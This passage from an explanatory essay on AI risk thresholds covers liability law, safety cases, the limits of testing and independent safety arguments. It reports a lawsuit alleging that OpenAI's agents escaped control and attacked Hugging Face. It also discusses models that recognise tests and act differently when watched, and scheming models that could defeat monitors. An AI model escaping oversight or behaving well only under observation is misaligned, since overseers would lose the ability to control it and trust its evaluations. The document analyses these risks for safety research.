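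The California Attorney General alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

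In an ordinary civil case, California has to prove its claims by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that they are more likely true than not. It does not have to prove that an attack was more likely than not to happen. Suppose the state shows that OpenAI probably knew of a 2% chance that its agents would break out, and that a reasonable company would have reduced that risk. The preponderance standard applies to what OpenAI knew and did, and the law of negligence or nuisance determines whether a 2% risk was too high. A society can therefore keep this standard in its courts and still limit AI companies to very low risks.

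The burden of production is harder for the state to meet, because OpenAI has most of the records. The Attorney General complains that the company answered subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted letters. If OpenAI had needed permission to run the test, it would have had to produce its evidence first, and the test would not have gone ahead without it. In a lawsuit, the state has to ask for the records after the damage, and the court has to decide how much to infer from what is missing.

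The European Union has made this kind of proof easier for injured people. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. If the claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product broke mandatory safety rules, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

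If complicated technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the directive requires the claimant to show only that a defect, or its connection with the damage, is likely. The court must then presume the defect or connection, and the company can try to disprove it. This resembles *res ipsa loquitur*, which also helps an injured person who can't see how the accident happened. The directive doesn't specify what probability counts as "likely".

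These presumptions work best for serious but limited harms, such as an AI medical device injuring a patient. They do little to prevent a catastrophe. As in Shavell's example of the nuclear plant, a developer that could never pay for the worst outcome has too little reason to avoid it, even if its victims could easily prove their case. The directive also would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because the directive compensates individuals rather than companies, and the experimental models were not on the market.

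## Whether evidence about AI systems can meet a very high standard

A ceiling of 0.25% on the risk of catastrophe is of little use unless someone can tell whether an AI system is below it. Many researchers and companies hope that developers can show this with safety cases. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that the regulator sets a goal and the operator shows how it will meet it, because detailed rules tend to fall behind a fast-changing technology. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Britain extended the approach to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 and, most recently, to high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

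### What a safety case contains

A safety case begins with a broad claim, such as that releasing an AI system does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Its writers break this into narrower claims until each one rests on evidence, such as a test result. At each step they must explain why the narrower claims are enough to establish the broader one. Reviewers then look for reasons to doubt the case, which engineers call defeaters. A reviewer may have evidence that a claim is false, distrust the evidence for it, or accept the evidence but deny that it supports the claim.

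The simplest argument for an AI system's safety is that the system lacks the ability to do serious harm. If it has that ability, the developer must argue either that safeguards will control the system or that people can trust it not to do such harm.

Under Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing safety cases, reviewers should accept a case only if they cannot think of any new information that would change their judgment. They must refute every doubt or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. The method also separates how safe the system is from how confident the reviewers are. For example, an engineer might be 95% confident in the argument that a system's chance of failing is below one in a billion per hour.

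### How small doubts add up

Suppose a safety case needs twenty independent claims to be true, and its reviewers are 99% sure of each. The chance that all twenty are true is 0.99^20, or about 82%.

Real cases can be much larger. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) reports that six published cases, including one for a ventilator, had an average of 144 claims and 110 pieces of evidence. The table shows how quickly confidence falls, and how sure reviewers would have to be of each claim to meet two overall standards.

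| Independent claims, all necessary | Overall confidence if each is 99% sure | Needed for each if the standard is 95% | Needed for each if the standard is 99.75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 93% | 99.27% | 99.964% |
| 20 | 82% | 99.74% | 99.987% |
| 110 | 33% | 99.95% | 99.998% |

Claims in a real case are rarely independent, since several of them may depend on the same team, budget or test. With 99% confidence in each of twenty claims, confidence that all of them are true could range from 80%, if no two are ever false at the same time, to 99%, if they are always all true or all false together.

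The chance of catastrophe is lower than the 18% chance that some claim is false, because a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety fails. If a false claim led to catastrophe one time in twenty, the risk would be about 0.9%, which is still more than three times the 0.25% ceiling.

### The 2025 study of confidence

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to an AI system that criminals might use to invent new kinds of cyberattack. They filled in a published safety case template with hypothetical details. Since nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, the case relies on catching them after release. The developer claims it would detect any new kind of attack within one day, revise the safety case within another five, and take the system offline within one more. It also claims that an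 attack would not do more than $1 billion of damage in those seven days, because no new kind of attack ever has.

The seven-day claim has seven components: the three time limits, a supporting assumption for each, and the assumption that no time passes between the steps. Barrett and colleagues gave the components illustrative probabilities, such as 60% for detecting an attack in time and 90% for revising the safety case in time. Multiplying these probabilities gave a confidence of about 20% in the whole claim. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts and does not require the components to be independent, gave a confidence of zero. To reach 95% by either method, reviewers would have to be about 99.3% sure of every component.

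It may be possible to prove a recorded test score to a very high standard. Proving that executives would switch off a profitable system within a day is much harder, because that is a forecast of how people will behave under pressure.

To make such forecasts more repeatable, Barrett and colleagues used 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, as a panel of experts. The copies played 40 different roles and revised their estimates over up to five rounds. The researchers first tried the panel on 100 forecasting questions with known answers, then asked it about eight doubts that the template's creators had listed. The panel's estimates of the chance that a doubt was justified were between 62% and 73% for seven of the eight, including the concern that developers have little incentive to shut a system down. Ten repetitions gave similar results. However, copies of one model are likely to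 share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right.

Bloomfield and Rushby give little weight to the absolute numbers their method produces, and recommend using them to compare versions of an argument. One reason is that multiplying probabilities lowers a developer's score when it adds a necessary step it had overlooked, even though the step improves the argument. Barrett and colleagues also cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative opinion of numerical confidence and only one had a positive opinion.

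Labour is probably not the main obstacle. Diemert and Weber estimate that assigning numbers to a case with about 350 parts would take 13 to 26 hours, depending on the method. But their estimate allows an average of five minutes to judge each piece of evidence, and checking whether a test of an AI system measured the right thing could take far longer.

### What testing can show

If a system's failure rate is *f*, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When *f* is 0.1%, this chance drops below 5% after 2,995 trials, so a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4,700 in total.

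The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of 0.1% or more would pass all the trials at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the system is safe, which a reviewer can calculate only by starting with a prior probability. If the reviewer starts by giving a 50% probability to a failure rate of 0.1% and 50% to a rate of zero, 3,000 trials without a failure reduce the probability of the higher rate to about 5%, and about 6,000 reduce it to 0.25%.

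A failure rate just below 0.1% could mean almost 1,000 failures in a million uses. If any one of those failures could be a catastrophe, and the risk over all million uses has to stay below 0.25%, the failure rate has to be below one in 400 million. Showing this would take about 1.2 billion trials without a failure.

Testing alone could not meet the aviation standard either. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a billion flight-hours would take about three billion hours of flying, or more than 340,000 years. Aircraft engineers can also rely on a detailed understanding of how their systems work. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, nobody has that kind of understanding of machine-learning models, so developers have to test them from the outside, which gives "very low confidence".

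Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that no finite set of tests can settle whether a general-purpose system is safe, because people can give it an unlimited variety of tasks. He also thinks the aviation figure is a useful analogy for AI but not a target, because advanced AI lacks the long accident records and well-understood ways of failing that aircraft have.

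### Models that can recognise a test

The calculation with 3,000 trials also assumes that the system behaves in the trials as it would in ordinary use. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) found that AI models could often tell records of tests from records of real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 records. It scored each model by the chance that the model would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three closed-source families.

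A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted or act differently because of it. Some models do notice unprompted. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the possibility of a test in up to a third of some runs. They also cite Anthropic's report that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models in its own tests very rarely voiced suspicion. Such counts are a lower bound on awareness, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

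There is also evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises an experiment by Schoen and colleagues (2025) in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's written reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. In another 2025 study, Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' awareness of tests and found that safety-related behaviour changed too, although the size and direction varied between models. A model might behave better in a test because it is being watched, or worse because nothing real is at stake.

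Suppose a model recognises nine out of ten tests as tests and always behaves well when it does. Then only about 300 of 3,000 clean trials provide any evidence about how it behaves in real use, and they show only that its failure rate there is below about 1%. If the model recognises every test, it will pass them all whether or not it is dangerous. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so clean trials provide no evidence about whether it is dangerous, however many are run.

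### The chance that the argument is wrong

A safety case might conclude that the risk of catastrophe is one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the risk if the argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full risk is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

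If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 10% risk of catastrophe if it is, the possible flaw adds 0.1 percentage points to the full risk. If the stated risk is one in a million, or 0.0001%, the full risk is then about 1,000 times the stated one. The table shows the full risk for the same stated risk under other assumptions.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Full risk if a flaw means a 1% risk | If it means a 10% risk | If it means a 50% risk |
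|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

In every case, the full risk is at least ten times the stated risk, but six of the nine results are still below 0.25%. The possibility of a flaw therefore makes it very hard to believe a claim that the risk is one in a million. Evidence can still meet a 0.25% ceiling if serious flaws are rare and a flawed argument does not usually mean great danger.

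Flaws do not seem to be very rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. In 1954, American physicists predicted that a nuclear test called Castle Bravo would have the force of four to eight million tons of TNT. They had left one reaction out of their model, and the actual force was 15 million tons. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

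A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety argument for a particle collider that had been running for five years. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions for so long, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would have been alive to observe it. After they repaired the argument, the estimated risk was even lower.

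One could object that a flaw might just as well mean the risk is smaller than stated. Ord and colleagues reply that a stated risk close to zero has almost no room to fall. Another objection is that their reasoning would forbid everything, since no argument can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They answer that there is no more reason to expect disaster from dropping the pencil than from holding on to it, so the two risks cancel. This answer does not help the developer of a powerful AI system, because there are specific reasons to think such a system could be dangerous.

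### Independent arguments

A second argument for safety can cover the cases in which the first one fails. The 2008 safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, used three arguments that any black holes it made would not be dangerous. Such black holes would be tiny and should evaporate at once. If they did not, they would be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which known physics makes unlikely. If both arguments failed, dense stars still live a long time even though cosmic rays constantly strike them, which limits how dangerous such black holes could be.

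If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is only 0.01%. But if the second is flawed in 30% of the cases where the first is, the chance is 0.3%, thirty times as high. For example, a model that behaves well whenever its inputs suggest it is being watched could defeat both a laboratory test and a monitoring system. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers cannot simply assume that different components will fail independently.

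One proposal is to add a guard, a simpler program that checks each action the AI system proposes and can block it. If the system proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 tasks and the guard misses one in 1,000 of those, only one task in a million leads to a dangerous action. A guard works best where checking an answer is easier than producing it. Checking that a chemical plant's temperature stays within safe limits, for example, is easier than checking that a large computer program contains no hidden sabotage.

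Outside reviewers offer another kind of independence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people spent about a day a week for three months reviewing a safety case for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case is meant to show that the model is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Its argument is that severe harm would require exceptional stealth, partly because ordinary oversight has kept all but the most skilled human employees from sabotaging the company.

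The reviewers found counterexamples that did not involve stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes. These examples weaken a step the safety case depends on, though they do not show that Gemini was dangerous.

Such reviews may be uncommon. In a pilot sample of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited independent verification of its main claim. The sample is small, but this result would be unlikely if the practice were widespread.

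### Staged release and narrower claims

Developers can also release a system in stages, first to a few users or with limited powers, and extend access as evidence accumulates. This evidence comes from real use, so it largely avoids the problem that a system may recognise a test and behave differently. But 3,000 uses without a failure are compatible with a failure rate just under 0.1%, so the next 30,000 uses could produce almost 30 failures. That is acceptable if the failures are small and the developer notices them, but staged release does not protect against a first serious failure that is catastrophic, or against a scheming model that behaves well until it has more power.

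Minor failures can still provide useful warnings. Ord and colleagues point out that if a risk estimate also predicts how often smaller accidents should happen, people can check that prediction against experience. The seven-day plan in the cyber-misuse case also depends on monitoring for problems after release. But Barrett and colleagues observe that a developer cannot be sure its monitoring will detect a kind of attack nobody has seen before.

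A developer can also make a narrower claim. It is easier to show that the chance of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion is below 1% than to show that a system poses no cyber risk at all. It is easier still if the claim covers only a version without internet access. But a narrower claim needs precise limits. DeepMind's safety case covers "internal deployment", and its outside reviewers could not tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The safety case also left "severe harm" undefined. Someone still has to address any risk the claim leaves out, either with another argument or by forbidding the uses that create it.

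Narrow claims can also stop being true. The reviewers noted that inability arguments depend on models lacking certain abilities, and that developers work hard to give their models some of those abilities, such as awareness of their own situation.

### What follows if nobody can meet the standard

One answer is that if nobody can yet meet the standard, nobody should release such a system. The difficulty of proving an airliner safe is no reason to let it carry passengers. If reviewers estimate a 5% risk of catastrophe after allowing for the chance that the safety argument is flawed, a 0.25% ceiling rules out release whether or not better evidence is possible. On this view, developers should do more research before building the system.

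Opponents argue that such a standard would mainly drive out careful developers. Some AI safety researchers doubt that any company could show that the risk from AI that outperforms the best human experts is below 0.25% if such AI arrives within a few years. Suppose favourable evidence had already reduced the chance that a model is scheming to 3%, and that a scheming model would certainly cause a catastrophe. To get the risk below 0.25%, the company would need further evidence that is more than 12 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. It would also have to protect the model from theft by the most capable governments. A company that stopped until it could do all this might fall years behind rivals that had not promised to meet the standard.

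Like the earlier argument about rivals, this objection is much weaker if regulators can enforce the standard on all developers. But even then, a company with a 1% risk and one with a 20% risk both fail a pass-or-fail standard, and neither gains approval by making a moderate improvement. Requiring both to publish their evidence and risk estimates would at least show which system is more dangerous.

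Safety engineers object to how both sides think about safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI researchers for trying to prove a finished model safe mainly by testing it for dangerous behaviour. Aircraft are safe because engineers reduce hazards throughout design and construction, not "because when planes are tested they do not crash". They argue that a safety case for AI should therefore begin before training and continue until the developer retires the system. It should record, for example, which dangerous material the developer left out of the training data and how it dealt with the remaining risks.

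This is also their reply to critics who think developers should collect evidence instead of writing safety cases. In their view, the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

Feakins and colleagues doubt that many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering will work for advanced AI, although they do not reject numbers altogether. To get around the problem of unlimited harm, they prefer the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Habli and colleagues similarly ask for an argument that covers the whole system, including its users and the setting they use it in, and that is more detailed when the system is more dangerous or less familiar.

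These proposals would improve the evidence, but they do not remove the need for a threshold. If a 10% risk of catastrophe remained after every reasonable precaution, it could be as low as reasonably practicable but still far too high. Feakins and colleagues accept that developers, regulators and users must decide how much remaining risk to tolerate. Two reviewers can also agree that an argument is clear and compelling while one thinks it leaves a risk of 0.1% and the other 5%. Stating their estimates would reveal the disagreement, even if neither could defend an exact figure.

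Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little firm evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Industries have adopted them largely because the idea seems sensible. After a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, was lost in Afghanistan in 2006, the official review warned that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. An AI developer that already intends to release its system has an obvious reason to treat its safety case that way.
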